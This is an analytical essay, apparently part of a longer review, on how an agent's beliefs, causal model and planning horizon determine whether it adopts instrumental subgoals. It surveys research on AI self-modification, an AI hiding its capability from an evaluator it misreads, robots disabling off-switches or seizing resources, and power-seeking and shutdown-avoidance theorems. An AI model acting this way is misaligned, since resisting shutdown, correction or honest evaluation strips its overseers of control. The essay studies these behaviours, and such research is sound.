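People can know the right statistics and still explain them with the wrong causal graph. Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2016, models such a person. The agent has a graph over a set of variables, and its belief about them all together is

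*p*ᴿ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = the product, over every *i*, of *p*(*x*ᵢ | parents of *x*ᵢ in the agent's graph).

Each factor comes from the true distribution *p*, so the agent is right about how often each variable takes each value, given the variables the agent regards as its direct causes. The product of the factors can still be wrong if the graph is wrong.

Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, uses an example called the Dieter's Dilemma to show how people come to value worthless actions. In a version with simple numbers, a man is healthy in half of all weeks, whatever he eats. A chemical in his blood is high only in weeks when he is unhealthy and not dieting. The chemical is a symptom and has no effect on his health. He believes that the diet lowers the chemical and that a low level makes him healthy, so he mistakes an effect of his health for a cause of it.

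Let *a* be the share of weeks in which he diets. The chemical is low in every healthy week and in every unhealthy week when he diets, so his record shows that he is healthy in 1/(1 + *a*) of the weeks when it is low. He is never healthy when it is high. Dieting always makes it low, so he expects to be healthy with probability 1/(1 + *a*) if he diets. Without the diet it is low half the time, so he expects half that probability. In his model, then, dieting raises his chance of health by

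1 / (2(1 + *a*)),

while the true effect is zero.

This imagined benefit is 0.5 if he hardly ever diets and 0.25 if he almost always does. If health is worth 1 to him and a week of dieting costs 0.2, he diets every week. If it costs 0.6, he never does. At a cost of 0.3, he diets two weeks out of three, because the benefit would look smaller than the cost if he dieted more and larger if he dieted less. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, in which a person's behaviour is the best choice given beliefs that the behaviour itself helps to produce.

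Lowering the chemical is an instrumental goal for this man, because he would stop dieting if he were guaranteed a low level anyway. In the true graph, no arrow leads from the chemical to his health, so he endures the diet for no benefit.

His average prediction does not reveal the mistake. When he diets two weeks out of three, he expects to be healthy with probability 0.6 in a dieting week and 0.3 in any other. The average is 0.5, which matches how often he is healthy. He would find the error if he compared his health in the two kinds of week, but he thinks the diet works only through the chemical, so he studies the chemical instead.

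### Why experience may leave a wrong model in place

According to *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023), Spiegler's framework fits inside a more general one by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. Their *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) distinguishes the objective game, which is the true environment, from each player's subjective model, which is a set of possible descriptions of how actions lead to consequences. The player learns by Bayes' rule which descriptions in the set fit best. The model is misspecified if the set does not include the true description.

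In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given the player's belief, and the belief includes only the descriptions in the set that come closest to the truth. Closeness is a weighted form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a single agent with no private information, it is

*K*(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(*x*) Σ_y *Q*(*y* | *x*) ln [*Q*(*y* | *x*) / *Q*_θ(*y* | *x*)].

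Here σ(*x*) is how often the agent takes action *x*, *Q* gives the true probabilities of the consequences *y*, and *Q*_θ gives the probabilities under description θ. Fit matters most for the actions the agent takes often, so the best-fitting description depends on what the agent does and can fit badly for actions it rarely takes.

In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, so her comments have no effect. If she criticises an above-average performance or praises a below-average one, her payoff falls by κ times the performance's distance from the average. Her best policy is therefore to be honest. But she believes the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of her comment,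 plus noise. Her belief ignores regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to come after extreme ones.

If κ is 2 and she starts out honest, the performances she criticises average −0.80 and the next ones average 0, so criticism seems to add 0.80. For the same reason, praise seems to take away 0.80. Criticism therefore looks better than praise by 1.60, which is enough to make her lie about good performances up to 0.80 above average. Once she praises only performances above that point, the drop after praise grows and criticism looks even better. Her behaviour stops changing when she criticises everything less than about 0.88 above average, which is about 81 per cent of performances. She then believes that criticism adds 0.33 and praise takes away 1.43. She loses about 0.26 per student by criticising unfairly, and gains nothing from it.

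The instructor has often tried both comments, and the results keep seeming to support her belief. Her mistake differs from that of an agent that is wrong about an action because it would lose too much by trying it. Economists say such an agent settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, and forcing it to experiment could correct its belief. More experiments would not help the instructor, because under every description she considers, a student who did well will do well again unless her comment changes that.

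Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it always settles down. They also assume that the players never question their initial set of hypotheses, so the result applies best to agents whose set is fixed. An agent that could add the hypothesis "my comments do nothing and good days are luck" might correct its mistake. By contrast, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, cite a theorem that a robust agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

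### Agents that do not foresee changes to themselves

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals applies only to an agent that knows changing its program will change what it does later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a formal model to find out when the argument works. Each action in the model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have from the next step on.

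The comparison covers three kinds of agent that add up utility over time and give less weight to later steps. They differ in how they judge the future and in what they expect to do in it.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to modifying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | Indifferent |
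| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

For an ignorant or realistic agent, the value of an action is the expected value of

*u* + γ*V*,

where *u* is the utility of the next step by the agent's present standards, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *V* is the value of everything after that. The ignorant agent works out *V* as if its present policy will stay in charge. The realistic agent works out *V* for the policy that the action will install. Nothing in the ignorant agent's calculation depends on the new policy. Theorem 15 follows from this: if two plans do the same things in the world but install different policies, the ignorant agent gives them exactly the same value. It may then change itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock as a case of self-modification.

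Suppose someone offers the coffee robot a new program that would make it fetch tea instead of coffee. Coffee is worth 1 to the robot and is certain if it refuses. The program also frees some memory, which is worth 0.01. An ignorant robot believes it would still fetch coffee under the new program, so it expects 1.01 from accepting and accepts. By its original standards, it ends up with only 0.01. A realistic robot foresees this result and refuses. The ignorant robot's false belief removes the subgoal of keeping its current program, which would have secured the coffee.

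An agent can also fail to protect its goals for reasons other than ignorance. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function to one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the change because it judges the future by the new function, and Theorem 14 shows that this choice is optimal for it. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent could represent self-modification correctly and still choose by the ignorant formula. So if the coffee robot accepts the tea program, an observer cannot tell whether the robot's model lacks the link from program to behaviour or the robot doesn't use that link when choosing. Adding the link to the model would change the robot's choice only in the first case.

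Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent will therefore resist designers who want to correct a mistake in that function. It may also remove its own habit of exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility by its own estimate. An agent that understands self-modification but is wrong about something else could then lose its means of discovering the error. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues leave the case where it must learn this to future work.

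### Options the agent does not know it has

Suppose the person in the kitchen would bring the robot beans if it asked, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.01. If the hopper is empty with probability 0.3, asking is worth 0.99, fetching is worth 0.9 and going straight is worth 0.7. A robot whose model leaves out the option of asking compares only the other two and fetches the beans itself. Its probabilities are all correct, and it chooses the better of the two options in its model.

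The robot never considers whether asking would work, which is different from judging it unlikely to work. Ortega (2015) explains in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* that the set of events in a probability model contains every yes-or-no question the agent can consider. Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of these events but does not add new ones. The usual calculation of the value of information has the same limit, because it covers only discoveries that the model already allows for. A designer can work around this limit by making the agent occasionally try unfamiliar actions, even when its own calculations give no reason to.

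A newly discovered option can abruptly change an agent's subgoals even if its final goal and other beliefs stay the same. Before the chess agent found the bug in its interface, it had no subgoal of reaching the command that changes its utility function. Tests up to then would have shown it trying only to play good moves. The absence of a subgoal is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do once it knows more of its options.

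### Aiming at states that cannot be reached

An agent may also believe in options that do not exist. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Some of these programs plan with a learned component, called a generator, that generates possible future situations. The planner picks a promising one as a subgoal. Sometimes the agent cannot reach the generated situation, and if the planner includes the rewards that would follow from it, it overvalues the plan.

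To study these errors, they built a small grid world in which they could calculate exactly which situations were reachable. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. If it reaches the monster before it has both items, the episode ends. Some imagined situations are always impossible, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are possible but can't be reached from the agent's current situation. For example, an agent that holds both items might plan to pass through a situation in which it holds neither, even though it can never put an item down.

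For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used an existing planner called Skipper. They trained it on 50 layouts of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million steps, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They tested it on 20 new layouts at each of four difficulty levels, with the agent starting empty-handed and far from the monster. About 3 per cent of the generator's proposals were impossible and about 5 per cent were temporarily out of reach.

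Small rates like these can cause a lot of trouble when a plan has several stages. A second planner, LEAP, chooses a chain of subgoals, and one unreachable subgoal makes the whole chain fail. If LEAP drew three subgoals at random and 8 per cent of proposals were bad, about 22 per cent of its chains would contain at least one bad subgoal. But LEAP searches for the chain that looks shortest rather than drawing at random, and an impossible shortcut can look very short. LEAP failed so often on the 12 by 12 grid that its reported results come from an 8 by 8 grid instead.

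Ordinary training does little to correct this mistake. A common method treats a situation the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target. This teaches the agent efficiently about targets it can reach, but gives it no examples of impossible targets, which it needs for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that learns to estimate how many steps it would take to reach each target. The estimate is one step plus the estimate from the next situation. It is zero on arrival and infinite if the episode ends without arrival. For an unreachable target, the estimate keeps rising, so the planner can reject that target. Half of the evaluator's training targets came from the same episode. Another quarter came from other episodes on the same layout, to train it on situations that were temporarily out of reach, and the last quarter came from the generator, to train it on impossible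 ones.

With the evaluator, both planners chose fewer unreachable subgoals and did better on new layouts. A third program, Dyna, which learns from imagined steps, also improved when it ignored steps that the evaluator rated very unlikely. These results all come from small grid worlds. Zhao and colleagues also fitted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more capable system, but lacked the computing power to report results for it.

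The evaluator changes the agent's subgoals by correcting one belief, about what it can reach, and leaves the reward alone.

### An AI that misreads its evaluation

When the environment contains other agents, a model can be wrong about what they know, want and believe. An influence diagram with several agents shows each agent's decisions and utilities in one graph, usually on the assumption that all the agents share the same correct view of the game. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption in their incomplete information multi-agent influence diagrams. Each possible view of the game consists of a graph and every agent's probabilities over the possible views. This lets an analyst represent what one agent believes about the game, what it believes another agent believes, and so on.

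In the main example, a human is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The AI has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It sees its own capability and then reports either "high" or "low". The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The human is testing for honesty and can see the AI's true capability, so they deploy the AI only if its report is true.

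The AI thinks this is a test for dangerous capabilities. In its model, the human sees only the report, gets 1 for deploying an AI with low capability, and gets −5 for deploying one with high capability. This model is missing the arrow from the AI's capability to the human's decision, and its payoffs for the human are wrong.

Foxabbott and colleagues predict what the AI and the human will do by starting from the innermost belief and working outwards. Suppose the AI thinks that the human expects truthful reports. Then the AI expects the human to deploy it exactly when it reports "low", so it always reports "low". The human knows what the AI believes and foresees this, so the human's best response is to deploy the AI when "low" is true and not otherwise. The AI's payoffs can then be calculated from these choices.

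| AI's policy | Expected payoff in the AI's model | Expected payoff in the true game |
|---|---|---|
| Always report "low" | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 |
| Report honestly | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 1 |

The AI believes each of its two policies has the other's value. Its goal of getting deployed is the same in both games, but this mistake leads it to hide its strength instead of telling the truth. The human also does worse, averaging 0.9 instead of the 1 they would have received with an honest AI.

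Correcting only one of the AI's two mistakes would remove its reason to hide its capability, but it would need both corrections to have a reason to be honest. If it learned that the human can see its capability but still thought that the human wanted low capability, it would expect the human to ignore its report, and both policies would be worth 0.8 to it. If it learned that the human wants honesty but still thought that the human could see only the report, it would expect a trusting human to deploy it whatever it said, and both policies would be worth 1.

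Standard game theory does not handle this case well. A common approach assumes that the players started with the same probabilities and differ only because they saw different evidence. Here that shared starting point would have to give the true game a probability of zero, yet the human is certain of it. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's, exists but predicts too little. The human gives no probability to the game that the AI imagines, so the human's policy in that game can be anything, even random. But the AI believes that the human takes that game seriously, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour. Working outwards from the innermost belief avoids this problem, but the analyst has to know or assume that belief.

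### An agent that thinks it may be in a simulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how a belief about other agents could restrain a powerful AI even if those agents do not exist, which he calls anthropic capture. An AI might give some probability to being in a computer simulation whose makers are watching its behavior and will reward or punish it. It would then have a reason to do what it thinks they want. Bostrom remarks that an imaginary simulator could restrain an AI more firmly than a thick steel door.

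Suppose the coffee robot wants a single cup of coffee. If it cooperates with people, it gets the cup with probability 0.9. If it seizes every machine and bag of beans in the building, it gets the cup with probability 0.99, unless it is in a simulation whose makers would stop it. If the robot gives probability *s* to being in such a simulation, it expects seizing everything to succeed with probability 0.99(1 − *s*), so it cooperates when *s* is more than 1/11, or about 0.09.

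Now suppose the robot values every extra cup as much as the first, and expects one cup from cooperating and a million from seizing everything. It cooperates only if *s* is more than 0.999999. A suspicion that would easily restrain an agent with modest wants has almost no effect on one whose wants have no limit. Such an agent also has the strongest reason to gather resources.

The argument also depends on the robot valuing simulated coffee. If the robot cares only about real coffee, the possibility of a simulation reduces the value of both plans by the same proportion, so the robot seizes everything whatever *s* is. The robot must also have some view of what the simulation's makers want. If it thinks they are as likely to reward seizing as to punish it, the two possibilities may cancel out.

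When anthropic capture works, it removes the subgoal of gaining resources and may create new ones, such as looking for signs of what the simulators prefer. It also gives the robot a reason to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it becomes convinced that it is not, the subgoal of gaining resources returns.

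## How far ahead the agent plans

Many convergent subgoals, such as saving money, learning how a machine works and securing a power supply, require effort or resources now and bring benefits later. An agent adopts such a subgoal only if enough of the benefit falls within its planning horizon, however accurate its model of the environment is.

### A robot that delivers coffee every hour

So far the coffee robot has had a single errand. Suppose it now delivers one coffee an hour, and in each hour there is a probability *p* of 0.05 that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It can disable the switch at the start, but it gives up one coffee to do so.

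If the robot looks *H* hours ahead, it expects *H* coffees with the switch disabled, before subtracting the cost. With the switch working, it makes the delivery in hour *t* only if nobody has pressed the switch by then, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Before the cost, disabling the switch therefore gains

*G*(*H*) = *H* − (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴴ) / *p*.

| Hours the robot looks ahead | Gain in coffees if it believes the risk is 5% | Gain in coffees if it believes the risk is 1% |
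|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 3.75 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 4.27 | 1.01 |

Disabling is worthwhile when the gain exceeds one coffee. With the correct risk of 5 per cent, this requires a horizon of at least 7 hours. If the robot believes the risk is 1 per cent, the horizon must be at least 14 hours. While the risk is small, the gain grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so dividing the risk by five only about doubles the horizon the robot needs.

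A robot that always looks six hours ahead never disables the switch, because it faces the same calculation every hour. Over 24 hours it delivers about 13.5 coffees on average, but it could have delivered 23, even after subtracting what it would lose by disabling the switch. If the job ended after six hours, leaving the switch alone would be the right choice.

Many planning programs use a discount factor γ instead of a sharp cut-off, so the coffee due in hour *t* counts for γᵗ⁻¹. If the job has no end, disabling then gains *p* / ((1 − γ)(1 − (1 − *p*)γ)). This exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.80 for a risk of 5 per cent, and above about 0.90 for a risk of 1 per cent. A common rule of thumb converts γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so these two thresholds correspond to about 5 and 10 hours.

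An observer cannot tell from a single choice whether an agent has a short horizon or a low estimate of the risk. A robot that believes the risk is 5 per cent and looks 7 hours ahead would give up at most 1.27 coffees to disable the switch, while one that believes the risk is 1 per cent and looks 16 hours ahead would give up at most 1.29.

### Myopic agents

An agent that counts only the next step is called myopic. Myopia removes only the subgoals whose benefits come later than the agent looks ahead. For the hourly robot, the gain over one hour is *p*, which cannot exceed 1, so a myopic robot will not give up a whole coffee to disable its switch. But if disabling the switch meant losing only 0.04 coffees, it would do so at a risk of 5 per cent. The robot with a single errand also disabled its switch, since it lost little by doing so and benefited within the errand.

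An agent can also search only one step ahead and still act on distant consequences. A chess program may consider a single move and score the resulting position with a learned estimate of who will win. If the coffee robot has a learned estimate of how much coffee it will deliver while it stays on, searching one hour ahead is enough to make it protect its switch. To judge whether an agent is myopic, an observer has to know how many steps it searches and what goes into its score for the next step.

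The benefits of gathering information also come later, so heavy discounting can stop an agent from doing it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that only seeks reward with one that also values reducing its uncertainty. Two of the tasks require several observations. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the planners behaved identically, making about two observations on the first task and six on the second. With γ at 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points on the first task and 7 on the second. At 0.9, discounting had made the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations needed.

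### Keeping options open

We know the hourly robot wants coffee, but similar reasoning may apply to agents whose goals are unknown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the average value an agent could get from that state onward, across many possible reward functions. They then ask which actions are best for most reward functions. To determine what holds for "most", they take any assignment of rewards to states, rearrange the rewards in every possible way, and count the arrangements that favour each action.

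The first results hold at every discount factor γ but require a strict symmetry. Suppose a left-hand door leads to one room and a right-hand door leads to two, all equally far away, and the agent stays in the room it picks. Whenever an arrangement of rewards makes the left door best, swapping the reward of its room with that of a room on the right makes the right door best. The right door, which keeps more options open, is therefore best under at least as many arrangements as the left. At γ = 0 this advantage can vanish, because the agent compares only the rewards of the next states.

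By contrast, Turner and colleagues prove their result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For most reward functions, these agents avoid staying forever in any one particular state, such as shutdown, if they can reach enough others.

Whether an agent prefers to avoid shutdown can depend on its discount factor, γ. For example, suppose a robot can either shut down permanently at once, or spend one step in a corridor and then stay forever in whichever of two rooms it prefers. Shutdown, the corridor and the two rooms have rewards of 0, 7, 9 and 10 in some order, and the robot collects the reward of its current state at every step, including in shutdown. It prefers shutdown when the shutdown reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the better room's reward.

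| Discount factor | Arrangements, out of 24, in which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 |

At γ = 1, the corridor doesn't matter and two-thirds of the arrangements favour staying on. At γ = 0.5, a poor corridor can outweigh a good room, and a majority favours shutdown. Thorstad's summary of these theorems extends the shutdown result to every discount factor, which the proof does not establish and this example contradicts.

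The theorems concern the best policies given the real transitions between states, so on their own they show which actions would serve an agent. Predicting what the agent will pursue requires redoing the count with the transitions it believes in and its own discount factor. If the robot in the example does not know about one of the two rooms, only half of the arrangements favour staying on, even at γ = 1.

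Turner and colleagues also warn that their result concerns where agents end up and may not show what they do on the way. In some environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They left suboptimal agents to future work, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) took up that case in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They argue that many ways of making decisions, even far from optimal ones, tend towards power-seeking as long as changing the agent's objective can easily redirect its choices.

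### Goals that survive training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit what the agent did in training, since training does not pick a goal from every possible reward function. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin sat at the end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. The paper assumes that training picks one of the fitting goals at random.

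The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It visited none of the reachable states in training, so swapping the rewards of any two leaves the goal compatible with training. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a revisitable state makes carrying on best. With *n* revisitable states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is two-thirds for two states and 90 per cent for nine.

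A state counts towards *n* only if the agent's expected visits to it, after discounting, add up to more than one. If the agent reaches a room at step *k* and never leaves, this requires

γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ) > 1.

A room two steps away counts only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, and one ten steps away only if γ is above about 0.82. Fewer states count for a less patient agent, which has a lower γ, so the result gives less reason to expect that agent to avoid shutdown.

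Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions openly, including a randomly chosen goal, non-negative rewards and a high discount factor. But their proof also relies on the agent acting optimally in a part of the environment it has never visited, which would require an accurate model of that part.

### When power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops step-by-step rewards and discounting. His agents choose in a decision tree and care only about final outcomes. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). The agent's utilities come from a random process that favours no outcome over another in advance.

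He makes this precise in several ways. If one position offers every lottery another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it also lets the agent improve on each of the other position's lotteries in every direction, almost every agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose it, and will accept some small risk to reach it. Survival usually fits one of these descriptions, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing.

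In real choices, one range rarely contains the other, because each option tends to open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also compares the size of the two ranges after relabelling the outcomes, which ranks more pairs of positions, but he proves that no such ranking can cover every pair. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. The other position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with the rest at 1/6 each.

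| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Predicting which position such an agent will prefer requires knowing something about its goals. This problem shrinks as the agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position serves any goal better. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less useful in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life.

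Tarsney's agents look all the way to the end of the tree and take its probabilities as given. The right tree for a short-sighted or mistaken agent stops at the agent's horizon and contains only the branches the agent believes are possible. A robot that looks one hour ahead expects a disabled switch to give it hardly any extra power.

Thorstad raises three objections to using such theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. He directs them at Turner and colleagues' version. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already seeking power over them, but not why the agent would seek that power.

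His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers could remove the danger by teaching them about it. If agents would instead see that its states are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to their choices. The first possibility requires changing the agent's beliefs, because an agent can seek Dreamland only if its model includes it.

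The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he isn't likely to commit a crime just because many rearrangements of his values would favour it. Training may likewise make some values far more probable than others. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still assume a random choice among those goals. Tarsney grants that he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

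The third objection seems right to me as a limit on prediction, though it does not affect the mathematics.

 An observer who knows an agent's goal and model can skip the counting and calculate directly, as with the hourly robot.

### Planning less far ahead with a poor model

The hourly robot gets less coffee with a short planning horizon when its model is accurate, but a short horizon can help when the model is wrong. Suppose the switch is a dummy, but the robot believes there is a 5 per cent risk each hour. It needlessly gives up a coffee if it plans seven hours ahead, but leaves the switch alone and keeps the coffee if it plans only six.

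Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can happen quite generally when an agent learns its model from limited data. They distinguish the discount factor the agent plans with, γ, from the one used to measure how well it does, γₑ. The planning loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both measured in the true environment with γₑ, at the state where the gap is largest.

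They prove that, with high probability, this loss is at most

(γₑ − γ)*R* / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2*R* / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2*SAN* / δ) / 2*n*).

Here *R* is the largest reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *n* is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *N* is the number of policies that could be best at γ for some set of transitions. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it shrinks as γ rises towards γₑ. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gets more data.

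*N*, the number of policies that could be best under some transitions, grows with the discount factor γ because a longer horizon gives the model more influence over the choice. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so its beliefs about what comes next make no difference. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and *N* is at least 256 for γ close enough to 1. An error in the model can then lead to a bad policy in many more ways. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) adds that errors also build up along the planned path, so they matter more with a longer horizon.

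The bound explains the direction of these effects better than their size. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, its first term alone is 98*R*, close to the 100*R* maximum that any agent could collect. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. The true loss first fell and then rose as γ increased, and the best γ was higher when the agent had more data. Khetarpal and colleagues found that good prior knowledge also made longer horizons worthwhile.

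Planners with learned models still show this trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the planner's usual setting.

These results matter for subgoals because a designer who tunes the horizon for performance will tend to lengthen it as the model improves. If the coffee robot's horizon goes from six hours to seven, the robot starts disabling its switch, even though its goal and its estimate of the risk haven't changed. Tests of the six-hour version would not have revealed this.

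### How far ahead language models plan

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps language models can plan without writing them out, and every model failed once a plan required enough steps. GPT-5.4 managed only one step more than the much older GPT-4o when neither had examples to follow, but it reached seven steps with worked examples in the prompt. Some smaller models that learned a planning strategy through extra training could use it on longer plans than they could learn directly. Models may therefore find it harder to discover the strategy than to use it.

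Other studies examine a model's internal activity while it writes. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses probes, small programs for predicting a model's later output from that activity. Early activity carried some information about the final answer, but it seemed to reflect a vague impression rather than a worked-out plan. The paper calls the models' horizon for precise planning myopic.

Such studies measure distance in different units. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time, and sets a window of eight tokens for one analysis. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that probed four tokens ahead in GPT-2 and up to three half-moves ahead in a chess program. The researchers chose these distances in advance, so a probe that succeeds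 at three steps does not rule out planning ten steps ahead.

Models do much better when they are tested on producing a complete plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly created planning tasks and checked the solutions with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. Gemini did worse when the researchers disguised the meaning of the words in the tasks, but remained competitive. A model with a low limit on internal planning could therefore still write long plans, using each written step to work out the next.

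Neither kind of test measures the planning horizon that determines whether an agent invests. A model might be able to work out a fifty-step plan yet give no weight to anything after the current conversation. Another might do hardly any search and still protect its access to a server for next month's work, because its training text contains many examples of people doing the same.

The length of task a model can complete is also a poor measure of how far ahead it plans. A model may finish a programming job that takes a person a whole day by making hundreds of small repairs, choosing each one from the latest error message. The myopic coffee robot could deliver coffee for a hundred hours, as long as nobody pressed the switch, without ever looking more than one hour ahead. Conversely, an agent on a ten-minute task could copy a password that it expects to need next week. To measure the planning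 horizon, an experimenter would have to keep what the agent gives up to take a step fixed, delay the benefit by different amounts, and check that the agent believes the benefit will come.

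## Mistaken beliefs about shutdown

A robot may look far enough ahead to benefit from staying on and still leave its off-switch alone. Avoiding shutdown becomes its subgoal only if it believes that:

- someone may shut it down before its work is done
- shutdown would end the work instead of just interrupting it
- it can do something to prevent shutdown
- the person's decision to stop it would serve its goal worse than its own decision to carry on.

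Small doubts about several of these can add up. For the coffee robot with a single errand, let *q* be the probability that the person presses the switch, *m* the probability that a press would end the errand for good, and *e* the probability that disabling the switch would work. If the robot treats these as independent, disabling the switch raises its chance of coffee by *q* × *m* × *e*, and is worthwhile when this product is more than 0.1. Suppose the robot correctly puts *q* at 0.3 but believes that *m* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.6. The product is 0.09, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If every press is in fact final and disabling always works, the true gain is 0.3. Either doubt alone would have left the product above 0.1.

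*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting what it would later choose, and does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it predicts will happen with the button unpressed, and tries to press the button if it prefers what it predicts will happen after a press. Both predictions depend on the agent's beliefs, so a mistake in either one can make an agent seek shutdown when it would otherwise avoid it.

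A robot whose only goal is to get coffee never has a reason to welcome being switched off, but one that shares a person's goals may have a reason, because the person may know better than the robot whether switching it off would serve those goals.

### Deferring to someone else's judgement

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off-switch or bypassing the person in some other way. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

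Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.2. If the person judges the action correctly with probability *r*, waiting is worth

0.6*r* − 0.4(1 − *r*) = *r* − 0.4,

so the robot waits only if *r* is more than 0.6. A robot that believes *r* is 0.55 expects 0.15 from waiting and acts at once. If *r* is really 0.95, waiting would have been worth 0.55, and the mistake about the person's judgement costs them both 0.35.

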